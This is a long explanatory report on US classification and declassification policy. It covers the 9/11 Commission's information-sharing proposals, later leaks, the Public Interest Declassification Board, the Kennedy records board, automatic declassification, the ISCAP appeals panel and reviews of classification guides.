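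Leonard was executive secretary of the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which rules on disputed documents. He put the share at more than half because he thought even the material the panel voted to keep secret was overclassified. He was in a good position to judge, but most of the panel's cases came from historians requesting old records, which are a poor guide to what officials classify today. William Crowell, who spoke for a task force of the private Markle Foundation, thought officials were right about 80 percent of the time when they first classified intelligence sources and methods, but kept them secret for too long. He thought they heavily overclassified the conclusions drawn from intelligence because they feared the conclusions would reveal the sources.

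### The remedies and what became of them

To address that fear, the 9/11 Commission recommended that officers separate the information from the account of how they got it when they first write a report, and circulate the information in the "most shareable, but still meaningful, form". In Mihdhar's case, that might have been his name, his passport number and the fact that he was a suspected al-Qaeda member with a US visa, which was all a border inspector needed. Anyone who needed more could ask, and the system would apply set rules to the request and record who had seen what.

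The commission wanted agencies to keep their own databases but make them searchable by other agencies, an idea it took from the Markle task force. It also wanted agencies to stop feeling that they owned information and accept "a duty to the information", which meant making it available. People usually remember this as a duty to share, and the Center for American Progress' *9/11 Commission Puts Spotlight on Secrecy* quotes the phrase with the missing verb inserted in brackets.

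Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, another witness at the hearing, worried that the government would withhold more from the public as its agencies shared more with each other. Shays gave an example from December 2003, when the government raised its terrorism alert over a possible hijacking of flights from Europe. He said every member of Congress and aide who received the classified briefing told him they would not fly to Europe. The public got only a general idea of the threat, and when Shays asked a senior Homeland Security official to describe it in an open hearing, the official refused. Leonard suggested that the details might have revealed how the government learned of the threat.

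The commission's only proposal for telling the public more was that the government publish the total intelligence budget and the amount for each agency. Opponents argued that adversaries could learn about American capabilities by tracking changes in the total. The commission replied that the total alone revealed little, and that without such figures it was hard to judge priorities or hold anyone accountable. The CIA's position was not very consistent. Aftergood pointed out that it had released the totals for 1997 and 1998 but still insisted on withholding budget figures from 50 years earlier. He hoped that if officials gave up this long-defended secret, they would give up other needless ones too.

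In December 2004 Congress passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act. It created a Director of National Intelligence to lead the intelligence agencies, wrote the National Counterterrorism Center into law, and required the President to set up an "information sharing environment" for intelligence on terrorism. The Senate's version would also have made the total intelligence budget public, but negotiators dropped that provision. Congress did not require disclosure until 2007, and the first figure, released that October, was $43.5 billion. The commission had also asked for each agency's share, which the government still doesn't publish, and the broader openness Aftergood hoped for did not follow.

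The 2004 act did not change the President's classification rules. Congress addressed classification more directly in the Reducing Over-Classification Act of 2010. The commission's own records became part of the backlog of files awaiting release.

### The leaks that followed

Many people inside the government came to think that sharing had gone too far. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave the website WikiLeaks about 250,000 State Department cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. Manning could read the cables because the State Department had put them on a Defense Department network as part of the effort to share more after 2001. Without that wider sharing, Manning could still have leaked the military reports but probably not the cables. After the leak, the State Department cut off access to the cables through that network.

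The later leaks fit the argument less well. Edward Snowden, a contractor who gave journalists a large collection of NSA documents in 2013, had been a systems administrator, and most of what he disclosed came from the agency he was working for. Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman in Massachusetts, posted classified reports on the war in Ukraine and other subjects to the chat service Discord in 2022 and 2023. He maintained computer systems and had no need to read the intelligence on them. Stricter enforcement of the need-to-know rule could have stopped him without reducing what agencies shared with one another.

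Critics of overclassification answer that the number of secrets itself added to the risk of leaks. When routine work involves classified papers, the government has to clear millions of people, any of whom may be careless or disloyal. The cables that Manning leaked, including the account of the Dagestan wedding, give this some support. More than half were unclassified, about 6 percent were Secret, and none were Top Secret. With fewer secrets, the government could have guarded the sensitive ones more closely.

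That answer has limits, because Manning, Snowden and Teixeira had jobs that would have required clearances even in a much smaller system. The commission's audit trail addresses this more directly, since it was meant to show who had opened what. Manning copied the cables in bulk onto a disc, and no automatic check stopped it. President Obama ordered agencies to tighten their controls in 2011, but those controls did not stop Snowden or Teixeira. Teixeira's supervisors needed no new technology to catch him looking at intelligence unrelated to his work. They told him to stop but let him keep his access.

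## The Public Interest Declassification Board, 2000–2026: more secrets than anyone can review

Congress never passed the secrecy law that Senator Moynihan wanted, but in December 2000 it created an advisory body he had proposed, the Public Interest Declassification Board. The board advises the President on releasing old secrets and on the rules for classifying new information. According to its reports, the government creates classified records much faster than people can review them for release.

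### Nine members who can only recommend

Under Title 50 of the U.S. Code, the President appoints five of the Board's nine members, and the leaders of the two parties in the House and Senate appoint one each. Members serve three-year terms, hold security clearances, and must be prominent in a field such as history, law or intelligence policy. With some limits, the law also treats them as having a need to know what is in the records they ask to see, so an agency can't refuse them access simply by saying they lack that need.

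But the board's members can't declassify anything. They can urge the President to order a search for records of great public interest, and they can advise agencies on how to improve their declassification programs. Under the U.S. Code, their recommendations to agencies become public after 60 days, which puts some pressure on agencies to respond. Congressional committees and their members can also ask the board whether a particular record should stay secret. The board gives its opinion to the President, who doesn't have to follow it.

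Congress was slow to support the board. The American Historical Association noted that the board did not receive annual funding until fiscal 2006, after the original law would have expired. The legislative history in the National Archives' *Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB)* shows that Congress extended the board's life four times, let it lapse for almost all of 2019, and then removed the expiry date.

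### A billion pages, read one at a time

The Public Interest Declassification Board's first report, *Improving Declassification* (2007), released in January 2008, examined the results of automatic declassification. When the policy began in 1995, nearly 700 million pages of unreviewed classified records had piled up at the National Archives. According to the report, officials had expected agencies to release whole groups of files without reading them, but agencies hired staff and contractors to read them. They declassified about a billion pages in 12 years, far above the pre-1995 average of 12.6 million a year. But the pace soon dropped, from 204 million pages in 1997 to under 38 million in 2006.

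The main finding was that nobody knew what this work was achieving. Agencies had no shared idea of which records were historically important, so the minutes of a major decision got no priority over routine paperwork. Hundreds of millions of declassified pages were still waiting for archivists to check them for private information and catalog them before the public could read them.

The members made 49 recommendations, according to the National Coalition for History. The most important led to Obama's National Declassification Center, which later cleared a backlog of about 400 million pages.

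Two other recommendations made much less progress. The board wanted agencies to review historically important subjects first, and it was still asking for this in 2014 and 2020. It also wanted them to log everything they declassified in a single computer system. Twelve years later, its members told the Senate intelligence committee in *Responses to Questions from Acting Chairman Marco Rubio* that the government still could not determine what it had declassified.

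### Why reviewers can't catch up

Suppose a State Department memo from the 1990s quotes a CIA report and a message the NSA intercepted. A State Department reviewer reads the memo line by line and sends it to the CIA, where another reviewer reads it and sends it back. Then someone at the NSA reads it too. Each reviewer works without much urgency and applies rules that the other agencies may never have seen. The process can take years. The board learned that within a single agency, at least five people read each record before its automatic declassification.

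Agencies do all this reading because one agency's reviewers can miss another agency's secrets. A diplomat may not notice that a detail in a memo could only have come from one informant, and agencies have several times found their own secrets in files that other agencies had already released. The intelligence agencies told the board that their sources and methods often need protection for 50 years or longer.

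The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Transforming the Security Classification System* (2012) described a culture of caution that paid little attention to efficiency. It said that reviewers tried to avoid all risk, which the executive order does not require, and routinely kept information secret without considering whether its release would do harm.

The method was already too slow for paper, and it can't keep up with digital records. In its 2012 report, the board estimated that one intelligence agency accumulated a petabyte of classified data every 18 months, or about 20 million four-drawer filing cabinets of text. One person can review about ten cabinets a year, so the board concluded that the agency would need two million reviewers. Because the petabyte takes 18 months to accumulate, the board's figures imply about 1.3 million.

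Both numbers overstate the task, because some of the data is presumably video or images and the 25-year rule covers only records of permanent historical value. But even if only one percent of the data needed review, the agency would need more than 13,000 full-time reviewers.

Presidential libraries illustrate the growth in digital records. George H. W. Bush's library holds less than 2 terabytes of digital material, Clinton's 4, George W. Bush's 80 and Obama's 250, according to the Public Interest Declassification Board's *A Vision for the Digital Age* (2020). These totals include websites, social media and other material that was never secret, so they don't show how much classified data there is to review.

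Spending on declassification has not kept up with spending on the classification system as a whole. Agencies spent $102 million on declassification in fiscal 2017, about half of one percent of what the government spent on the whole system. Total spending had more than doubled in ten years, while declassification spending had barely changed since at least 2013. When the board surveyed agencies for its 2020 report, none used software to review records, only to track them, although a CIA-sponsored trial of such software on emails from the Reagan administration had gone well.

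### Proposals that agencies resisted

When Obama issued the current executive order in 2009, he also asked the board to design a more fundamental reform. The board responded with its 2012 report, which made 14 recommendations. Its main finding was that the system "keeps too many secrets, and keeps them too long", largely because officials classify by habit and avoid risk when they should weigh it.

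The Board's members wanted to reduce the three levels of classification to two by keeping Top Secret and merging Secret and Confidential into a single lower level. Clearances, safes and computer networks already came in only two grades, and officials who couldn't tell Confidential from Secret tended to choose Secret.

The members also proposed a "safe harbor" for officials who were unsure whether to classify information and decided in good faith not to. This protection would have countered the one-sided penalties that earlier inquiries had criticized. Under another proposal, some information, such as details of a military operation, would have lost its classification automatically once the operation was over.

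The plan for two levels risked increasing the protection given to Confidential material. The State Department made 61 percent of its original classification decisions at that level, and if officials simply moved the material up to the new lower level, it would get as much protection as Secret material did. The board insisted that much of it should become unclassified instead, but that depended on the same officials changing their habits. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Advisory Board Urges White House to Lead Secrecy Reform* (2012), the Joint Security Commission had also recommended two levels in 1994, but the government eventually abandoned the idea as unworkable.

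Agencies disliked much of the report. The board's chair, Nancy Soderberg, warned Obama that there was "little recognition among Government practitioners that there is a fundamental problem". She asked him to appoint a White House committee to push the changes through. The 2009 order remains in force, and it still has three classification levels and no safe harbor.

In its 2020 report, the board found that the classification system, built for paper, could not handle digital records. It asked the President to put one cabinet-level official, preferably the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of redesigning the system. The Federation of American Scientists' *PIDB Urges Modernization of Classification System* linked this request to the continued lack of progress on the board's earlier advice.

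The board had already tried the idea out on the deputy heads of the 16 intelligence agencies in late 2018. They all agreed that the system was outdated and could not handle large volumes of digital data. But their agencies would not give up any authority over their own records, and the deputies couldn't explain how the agencies would review the data themselves. Their written reply arrived in January 2019, after the board had legally ceased to exist.

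The Director of National Intelligence's office did not want the job. It argued that it had authority over classification only in the intelligence agencies, which leaves out much of the Defense Department and all of the Energy Department's nuclear weapons work. The board replied that the President could give the office more authority and that it already ran the government's system for security clearances. The board did not really answer another objection, that the director is responsible for protecting intelligence sources and so might not be the best person to speed up the release of files that mention them. Senators were still trying to create such a post by law in the U.S. Congress' *S. 1541* (2023).

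The White House had begun its own reform effort by then. *Senators Get Update on Administration's Classification System Reform Efforts* (Edwards, 2022) reported that Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, had told two senators about it in a letter. In early 2023 the board held a two-day conference in Texas on revising the 2009 order, and Haines spoke there (Unredacted, *Public Interest Declassification Board Meets at LBJ Library*, 2023). The board had told the Senate in 2020 that the order was "wholly outdated" and that the country needed a new one designed for digital data. In October 2023 it sent President Biden a letter on reforming the order, but he left office without replacing it.

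### The 9/11 Commission's records

The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (May 2026) is less about redesigning the system and more about two sets of records that the 9/11 Commission left behind. The board's members saw the difficulty of getting these records released as typical of the system's wider failings, and they asked the government to give the records priority. They also asked for stable funding for the board.

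One record was a 7,000-word summary of what the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence report, had contained about al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden and Afghanistan in the three years before the September 11 attacks. The others were 17 records of the 9/11 Commission's interviews with President Bush, Vice President Cheney, senior security officials and outside experts. The commission had wanted the public to see its records.

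The daily briefs contain some of the government's most sensitive intelligence, and the White House had not kept them among its own records since the start of the Reagan administration. In its first report, the board had asked the President to keep them there and not to block their review by claiming executive privilege, a President's right to keep advice confidential.

According to *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026), a post on the board's blog, the board asked for the summary instead of the briefs because reviewing all the briefs would have involved a large volume of sensitive records at several agencies. Former members of the commission also thought the summary especially valuable, and researchers could use it to decide which briefs to request.

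The board says it pressed for these records for nearly two decades, but the specific requests it describes are more recent. In 2021 it held a public meeting about them and wrote to President Biden. In 2022 it appealed to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), which can overrule an agency, for the summary's release. That November the government released a redacted record of the interview with Bush and Cheney, then released nothing further for more than three years. The board held another public meeting at the Capitol in January 2026 and wrote to President Trump on June 30. The National Security Council then directed the appeals panel to review the records.

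The government released the summary on September 11, 2026, the 25th anniversary of the attacks. With it came the records of interviews with five people:

- Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser
- Samuel Berger, who had held the same post under President Clinton
- Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism coordinator
- George Tenet, the CIA director
- Michael Scheuer, who had run the CIA's Bin Laden unit

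The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Long-Sought 9/11 Records Now Declassified and Available to the Public* (2026) also mentions interviews with Clinton and Vice President Al Gore but does not list them among those released. It is unclear how many of the 17 interview records remain closed, because the commission may have interviewed some people more than once.

On the same day, the CIA released 71 items from the daily briefs themselves, more than 100 pages in all, dating from February 1998 to the day after the attacks. One from September 1998 warned that al-Qaeda "may fly an explosive-packed airplane into a US city" (quoted in Kinnard 2026, *CIA releases dozens of presidential daily briefs on bin Laden and al-Qaida*). The CIA presented the collection as evidence that its analysts had tried to warn two presidents while working from very imperfect information. The agency had an obvious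 interest in telling that story, which may have made the release easier.

### What advice can achieve

It is hard to say how much of this the board brought about, because the anniversary was approaching, members of Congress wanted the records out, and Trump had made releasing historical secrets one of his policies. The board has the best claim to credit for the summary, which it describes as a direct result of its 2022 appeal. That is plausible, because the appeal put a particular document in front of people who could release it. But the commission finished its work in 2004, and under the 25-year rule its records were due for automatic declassification by the end of 2029 anyway. The board therefore sped up the release by perhaps three years, or more if the agencies would have obtained an exemption.

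Presidents have tended to follow the board's advice when it let agencies keep control of their own secrets, as with the declassification center. The 9/11 records were a single exception that set no precedent for other files. Agencies resisted the proposal to give one official authority over all their records, and the board had no means of overcoming their resistance.

Giving the Public Interest Declassification Board power to release records would help with that, but it would also let nine outsiders, paid by the day, overrule the agencies that have to deal with the consequences of a mistake. The members have clearances and could hear an agency's objections first. Still, Presidents have good reason to be careful about handing over that power, and the board has not made it a central demand, looking to Congress for help instead. In July 2026 it held an open meeting at the Capitol on what laws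 requiring the release of records should contain.

The board has had more success asking for particular documents than asking for a new system, but releasing particular documents does very little to reduce the volume of secrets. The appeal for a single 7,000-word summary took about four years. At the rate the board estimated in 2012, one intelligence agency would have added more than two petabytes of classified data in that time.

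## Deadlines and outside reviewers for old secrets

The Moynihan Commission's proposed limits of 10 and 30 years never became law. But when the commission reported in 1997, the government was already trying other ways to take decisions about old secrets away from the agencies that had classified them. Congress had given an independent board power over the records of President Kennedy's assassination. President Clinton had ordered agencies to open most historical records at 25 years and had set up a panel to hear appeals against refusals to declassify.

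### The Kennedy assassination records

Oliver Stone's 1991 film *JFK* revived suspicions that the government was hiding something about Kennedy's assassination. Congress responded with the *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992*, under which all government records about the assassination carried "a presumption of immediate disclosure". Agencies had to search their files and send what they found to the National Archives. An agency that wanted to withhold a name or a paragraph had to give a review board "clear and convincing evidence" of harm. The board weighed that evidence against the public interest and voted to release the passage or postpone its release, and only the President could overrule it.

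This reversed the usual burden. Under the ordinary rules, officials must be able to describe the damage from disclosure but seldom have to do so. Here, an agency could keep information secret only if it made the case for doing so.

The Assassination Records Review Board had five members, trained in history, archives and law, and none worked for the government. According to its final report (1998), it was the first outside group with the power to order agencies to declassify documents. Its members and staff had high-level clearances and could search any agency's files. Agencies also had to describe their searches in signed declarations, under penalty of perjury.

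At first the board reviewed the records one at a time, although the agencies wanted it to rule on whole categories. Its votes gradually formed what it called a "common law" on recurring questions, such as when to release the name of a CIA officer or an FBI informant. Once agencies could predict the votes, they began releasing records without waiting for one. The board voted on more than 27,000 records that agencies had redacted, and agencies agreed to release over 33,000 more. By 1998 the collection held more than four million pages. That total includes material that was never in dispute, so the 60,000 contested records are a better measure of the board's work, although some of its votes kept passages closed.

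The board's work was slow and expensive. Its members took office 18 months after the act passed, and by then agencies had begun processing records without the board's guidelines and had to redo much of the work. The staff read hundreds of documents for every relevant one they found. Some of the agencies' objections were serious. In 1996 the FBI appealed to the President over files on its foreign counterintelligence work. Releasing them could reveal whom it had watched and how.

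The act also required agencies to release everything by October 26, 2017, 25 years after it became law, unless the President certified that an identifiable harm outweighed the public interest. That day, President Trump released nearly 2,900 records but postponed others at the urging of the CIA and the FBI. In 2018 he delayed the release of the remaining redacted material until 2021. President Biden postponed it again, released more than 13,000 documents in December 2022, and in June 2023 made what he called his final certification, which left some passages closed. In January 2025 Trump ordered the release of the rest, and in March the National Archives posted tens of thousands of pages. They included the Social Security numbers of living people, which a careful review would have removed.

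The deadline slipped by more than seven years. The Assassination Records Review Board had closed in 1998, so when agencies asked for more time, they dealt directly with the White House and no independent body tested their evidence. The board had anticipated this problem and recommended a successor group to oversee the act, along with an appeals procedure that would keep the burden of proof on the agencies.

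### Opening records at 25 years

Clinton's Executive Order 12958, which took effect in October 1995, covered historical records on every subject. Before then, a classified record normally stayed closed until someone reviewed it and decided to release it. The order gave agencies five years to review their files more than 25 years old and claim exemptions before automatic declassification began. ISOO's *1997 Annual Report* called the order "a radical departure from the secrecy policies of the past".

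| Fiscal year | Pages declassified |
|---|---|
| 1980–1994, yearly average | 12.6 million |
| 1995 | 69 million |
| 1996 | 196 million |
| 1997 | 204 million |
| 1998 | 193 million |
| 2003 | 43.1 million |
| 2004 | 28.4 million |
| 2016 | 43.9 million |
| 2017 | about 46 million |

The figures for 2003 and 2004 come from ISOO's *2003 Annual Report* and *Report to the President 2004*, and the 2016 figure comes from the National Archives. The 2017 figure is 55 percent of the 83.8 million pages that agencies reviewed that year, according to Unredacted's *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President* (2019). The categories of review behind these totals changed somewhat, but not enough to explain a fifteenfold rise.

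The automatic rule did not cause all of that rise, because the total had already jumped in fiscal 1995, before the rule took effect. ISOO's *1995 Report to the President* linked that jump to a separate order, in which Clinton declassified selected groups of records at the National Archives in bulk. The Cold War had also just ended, which made many old files less sensitive. Still, the number of pages declassified nearly tripled in the first year of the new rule and stayed near 200 million for three years.

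The pace then fell, partly because agencies had dealt with the easiest files. Congress also passed the Kyl-Lott amendment in October 1998, after nuclear weapons information turned up in files that agencies had already released. It required reviewers to check records page by page for such information unless a set of files was highly unlikely to contain any. There is a good argument for this check, since a bomb design is still dangerous after 25 years and nobody can take back a page once it is public. But it meant that agencies had to stop releasing many boxes unread, so declassification of those boxes was no longer automatic.

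Clinton also postponed the deadline, and in 2003 President George W. Bush reset it to December 31, 2006. ISOO's *2005 Declassification Report* (2005) explained that old records had to be "declassified, exempted, excluded, referred to other interested agencies, or appropriately delayed" by that date. Of these outcomes, only declassification opens a record. Declassification did not return to its 1990s volumes as the new deadline approached, and agencies declassified even less in 2004 than in 2003.

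Agencies also released a smaller share of the pages they reviewed. ISOO estimated that they had reviewed about 1.4 billion pages by the end of 2004, and they had declassified more than a billion. In 2016 they reviewed 102 million pages and declassified 43 percent of them. Reviewers may have become more cautious, or the remaining files may have been more sensitive, but page counts can't show which.

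To exempt information, an agency must list what it wants to protect in a declassification guide and get the appeals panel's approval. The panel can allow exemptions at 25, 50 and 75 years. In the round that ended in August 2019, it approved guides from all 23 agencies that submitted them, but only after asking what damage releasing each item would do. According to the National Archives' *Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) Mandatory Declassification Review (MDR) Forum* (2019), the panel significantly narrowed the power of Defense Department agencies to exempt information on the grounds that its release might harm foreign relations. Those agencies then had to refer much of that information to the State Department or the defense secretary's office.

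Such referrals are the main reason critics such as Goitein say the rule is automatic only in name. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that the National Archives holds the old records but lacks authority to declassify other agencies' information in them, so it has to send the files back to those agencies. As a result, American researchers have sometimes learned about their own government's history from Moscow. Blanton (2016) told Congress in *Testimony of Thomas Blanton* that his organization had obtained Mikhail Gorbachev's transcript of his 1989 summit with President George H. W. Bush two decades before Bush's library could declassify the American one.

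In fiscal 2024 agencies had the equivalent of only 390 full-time staff on automatic declassification and 539 on requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), according to the Information Security Oversight Office. The State Department has too many cables for people to read, so it has begun using artificial intelligence to help review them. It had put 450,000 cables through this process by June 2024.

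### The appeals panel

The 1995 order also created the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). Its members come from the departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Council. The CIA votes when the case involves its own information. The panel decides by majority vote, as Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017) noted, so the other members can outvote an agency that wants to keep a secret.

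A case starts when someone asks an agency to review a particular document, which the agency must then do. Any US citizen, permanent resident or American organization can make the request, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). If the agency refuses to declassify the document, the requester appeals first within the agency and then to the panel. Requesters can also go to the panel if the agency has not answered the request within a year or an internal appeal within 180 days. The panel's staff collect the documents, specialists from the member agencies discuss them, and the members vote. An agency head who loses the vote has 60 days to appeal to the President before the document is released.

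| Period | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1996 to the late 1990s | 151 | 54% | 29% | 17% |
| May 1996 to December 2002 | 355 | 29% | 47% | 24% |
| May 1996 to about 2011 | 1,195 | 24% | 40% | 36% |
| 1996 to 2019 | 3,168 | 32% | 43% | 25% |
| Fiscal 2024 only | 33 | 61% | 18% | 21% |

The first two rows are the running totals of ISOO and ISCAP. The totals to 2019 come from the National Archives, and those for 2024 come from ISOO. The third row comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *ISCAP to Provide Increased Disclosure of Its Decisions*.

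Overall, the panel has released more of about three-quarters of the documents it has decided. Blanton saw this as evidence that results change greatly once the agency that classified a document no longer decides alone. The share has varied widely, though. Subtracting each running total from the next gives about 59 percent for documents decided between 2003 and roughly 2011, and about 81 percent from then until 2019. In fiscal 2019 alone, the panel upheld secrecy in full for 41 of 88 documents.

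The 75 percent figure is also a poor guide to how much the government overclassifies, because the documents that reach the panel are unusual. In fiscal 2003, agencies declassified, wholly or in part, more than 96 percent of the pages they reviewed at people's request. They received 5,354 new requests that year and only 43 appeals. The panel therefore sees mostly documents that agencies have resisted releasing or never got around to reviewing.

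The people who appeal are also unusual. *Unlocking History* (2024), an article in LLRX, an online journal for legal researchers, reports that three researchers had filed 820 of the 1,195 pending appeals. People who know the archives well can often tell which refusals are weak, perhaps because another copy of the document is already public. Between 2015 and 2019, the three requesters who received the most from the panel won at least partial release of 363 of their 412 documents, or 88 percent.

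More than half of the panel's pending appeals reached it because an agency missed a deadline, according to ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026), so in many cases the panel is not overturning a refusal. A partial release may add pages or only a few words.

Even so, some of the releases are hard to reconcile with the earlier refusals. In 2024 the panel released in full a set of documents on American involvement in Laos in 1961, all of which had been entirely classified. But in 2026 it upheld the secrecy of a 1963 telegram from Kennedy's presidential library under the exemption for human intelligence, according to ISOO (2026). An informant's family may still be at risk after 60 years, and future informants will notice how the government treats past ones.

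The panel's greatest weakness is that it is slow. Its backlog grew from 221 appeals in fiscal 2010 to 1,286 in 2019. When its staff asked requesters whether they still wanted a decision, none withdrew. The panel decided 49 appeals in 2010, 24 in 2019 and 14 in 2024, when it also closed 44 without a ruling. At 14 decisions a year, it would need more than 80 years to rule on the roughly 1,200 still pending. In August 2026 it released 38 documents from the files of one of J. Edgar Hoover's assistant directors at the FBI, in appeal 2008-026.

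Agencies cause part of the delay. LLRX found that the panel was waiting for agencies to send the documents in 400 cases, 290 of which dated from before 2018. The panel can move faster when the White House wants it to. After the national security adviser sent a letter about a delayed volume of the State Department's official history, the panel declassified 60 documents in full or in part.

The panel's decisions have also done little to change what agencies do. According to the National Archives' *NARA and Declassification*, the classification order requires agencies only to "consider" them. LLRX compared the panel to an appeals court whose rulings the lower courts largely ignore, and noted that the panel publishes no real explanation of its reasoning.

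In August, ISOO (2026) tried to fix this with a notice telling agencies to rewrite their classification guides to match the panel's rulings and to apply those rulings in their own reviews. The notice also lets the panel send a case back to an agency that never answered, with a new deadline of up to a year. That may clear simple cases quickly, but it returns requesters to an agency that has already ignored them, and the notice sets no penalty if the agency ignores them again.

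### Why the courts release less

Requesters can also sue under FOIA for records an agency has withheld, as happened in 2026 over records of AI testing, but Exemption 1 protects properly classified information. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that judges could not review the decision to classify a document. Congress changed the law the next year, over President Ford's veto, to let judges examine the documents in private and decide for themselves whether the classification was proper.

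Judges seldom use that power to overrule an agency. They usually rely on a sworn statement from an official about the harm that release would cause, and give it "substantial weight". Under a standard that the federal appeals court in Washington has applied for decades, the agency generally wins if its explanation is "logical" or "plausible". Judges have a respectable reason to defer, since they know much less than intelligence officers about what an adversary could do with a detail.

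But a plausible explanation can be wrong. Blanton described a 1986 Pentagon document about strategy toward the Soviet Union. The Pentagon's Joint Staff blacked out parts of it in November 2016, although neither the defense secretary's office nor the National Security Council objected to releasing it all, and another Pentagon office had already released the full text in 2010. An official could have written a plausible statement about the danger of disclosing those passages, and a judge relying on it would have had no reason to doubt it. On the appeals panel, the official would have had to persuade people with the same clearances and similar experience.

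Lawsuits can still contribute indirectly to the release of records. Blanton's organization sued for two of President Johnson's daily intelligence briefs, and the CIA argued that all such briefs were exempt from release because they were themselves an intelligence method. The courts let the agency withhold the two briefs but rejected the exemption for all of them. In 2015 the CIA began releasing the briefs of Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, with many redactions. Blanton gave some of the credit to the agency's own historical advisers, so it is uncertain how much the lawsuit contributed.

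### Designs that led to release

The largest releases came when records would be declassified unless agencies acted. In the three years after the 1995 order took effect, agencies hired reviewers and opened nearly 600 million pages, about three times as many as in the 15 years before 1995. Deadlines worked much less well once agencies had learned that they could postpone them or meet them by referring files to someone else. The deadline for the Kennedy assassination records also slipped because the President could extend it and no one was left to argue against an extension.

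For disputed passages, independent reviewers' power to order release mattered more than a deadline. The Kennedy board and the appeals panel both had that power and repeatedly used it to release information that agencies wanted to keep secret. But the board also had a budget, a full-time staff and a single subject on which public pressure was intense. It dealt with some 60,000 records in four years, while the panel ruled on 3,168 documents in more than two decades. These totals somewhat overstate the board's advantage, because many of its records came from the same few files and raised the same questions.

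The board's decisions also affected records it never voted on. Agencies learned from its votes which disputes they would lose, and more than half of the contested records were released without a vote. The panel's rulings have rarely had that effect. The 2026 notice could change this if agencies do rewrite their guides, because one ruling on a type of information would then apply to every document that contains it. ISOO plans to have its inspectors check whether agencies have rewritten them.

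## Limits on who may classify and what

Releasing old secrets doesn't stop officials from creating new ones. Reformers have also tried to limit what gets classified in the first place, mainly by letting fewer officials classify information and by cleaning up the guides that everyone else follows. Agencies have greatly reduced the number of such officials and guides, but it is much less clear that they now keep fewer secrets.

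### Fewer officials, more classified documents

Congress has long suspected that too many people can classify information. Under congressional pressure, the executive branch cut the number of authorized classifiers from 1.5 million in 1957 to 55,000 in 1971, according to a 1976 CIA history of classification quoted in Unredacted, the National Security Archive's blog. Its author found "little evidence of a corresponding decline in the birth rate of classified paper".

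The history also suggests that this is because taking away someone's formal authority doesn't change office habits. In some CIA offices nobody could find a Confidential stamp, and if an officer forgot to mark a page Secret, the secretary did it automatically. One office routinely added codeword material, which carries extra restrictions, so that a small press on the seventh floor could print its reports the same day.

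The number of officials with original classification authority fell from a high of 7,149 in 1980 to 2,326 in 2012 (National Archives), but total classification did not fall with it. The sharpest drop, from 4,109 to 2,557, appeared in the figures for fiscal 2009, which agencies reported around the time President Obama told them to limit the authority (National Archives).

| Fiscal year | Officials with original authority | Original decisions | Derivative decisions |
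|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 6,654 | 2,508,693 | 7.9 million |
| 2001 | 4,132 | 260,678 | 32.8 million |
| 2009 | 2,557 | 183,224 | 54.7 million |
| 2017 | 1,867 | 58,501 | 49 million |

The first row comes from the Information Security Oversight Office's *FY 1988 Report to the President*, the second from its 2001 report, and the third from the National Coalition for History. Between 1988 and 2017, the number of officials fell by 72 percent and original decisions by 98 percent, while derivative decisions rose to about six times their 1988 number. The increase is hard to dispute, but the exact multiple means little because derivative totals are rough estimates and classified email barely existed in 1988.

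Even original classification decisions have not always fallen when fewer officials could make them. In fiscal 1988, the number of these officials reached a then-record low, but original decisions rose by 24 percent.

One reason is that the cuts did not affect derivative classifiers, who produce most classified documents. Another is that many of the officials who lost the authority were probably not using it. At one agency that the Information Security Oversight Office inspected in fiscal 2024, several officials with the authority had made no classification decision in more than a decade. At another, four officials had made none in nearly 15 years. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *DNI Supplemental Study to the Fiscal Year 2017 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2017) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency expected to cut its number of officials with the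 authority by 85 percent. If the agency could do without that many, they were presumably making few decisions.

### Retiring old guides

Derivative classifiers work from guides, so changing the guides ought to achieve more. The Energy Department tried this in 1995 with its Fundamental Classification Policy Review. Experts from the department and its weapons laboratories went through nuclear secrets topic by topic and recommended releasing many and guarding a smaller number more closely.

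Obama's 2009 order required every agency that classifies information to review its classification guides at least once every five years. In the first round, which ended in 2012, agencies canceled or merged 869 of 3,103 guides, according to the National Archives announcement that Price (2012) reposted. In 2017 the Navy cut its guides from 936 to 421, the Army eliminated 77 of 486, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, canceled 29 of 189.

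The Federation of American Scientists, which collected the 2017 figures, called the results "modest but positive". Most of the canceled guides covered programs that had ended or technology that nobody used anymore, so canceling them released very little. But it did prevent anyone from citing them to classify anything new.

| Review | Guides at the start | Canceled or merged | Reported changes to secrecy |
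|---|---|---|---|
| National Reconnaissance Office, 2012 | 67 | 37 | 5 items moved to a lower level |
| Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2017 | 73 | 12 | No change in how long anything stays classified |
| Department of Defense, 2022 | 2,139 | 375 | 1 classification period shortened, 3 lengthened |

The rows come from the National Reconnaissance Office's *Final Report on Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2012), the 2017 review by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2022 Fundamental Classification Guidance Review* (2022). The second row is a little unfair to its office, which also cut the number of entries that barred sharing with foreigners from 95 to 15.

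The Pentagon's 2022 form helps explain the pattern. Officials had to confirm that they had considered whether any information should be declassified or moved to a lower level, and they did. They then had to report how many guides they had canceled and how many classification periods they had changed, but not how many facts they had declassified. The later reviews mostly counted documents, whereas the Energy Department's experts had started from the information.

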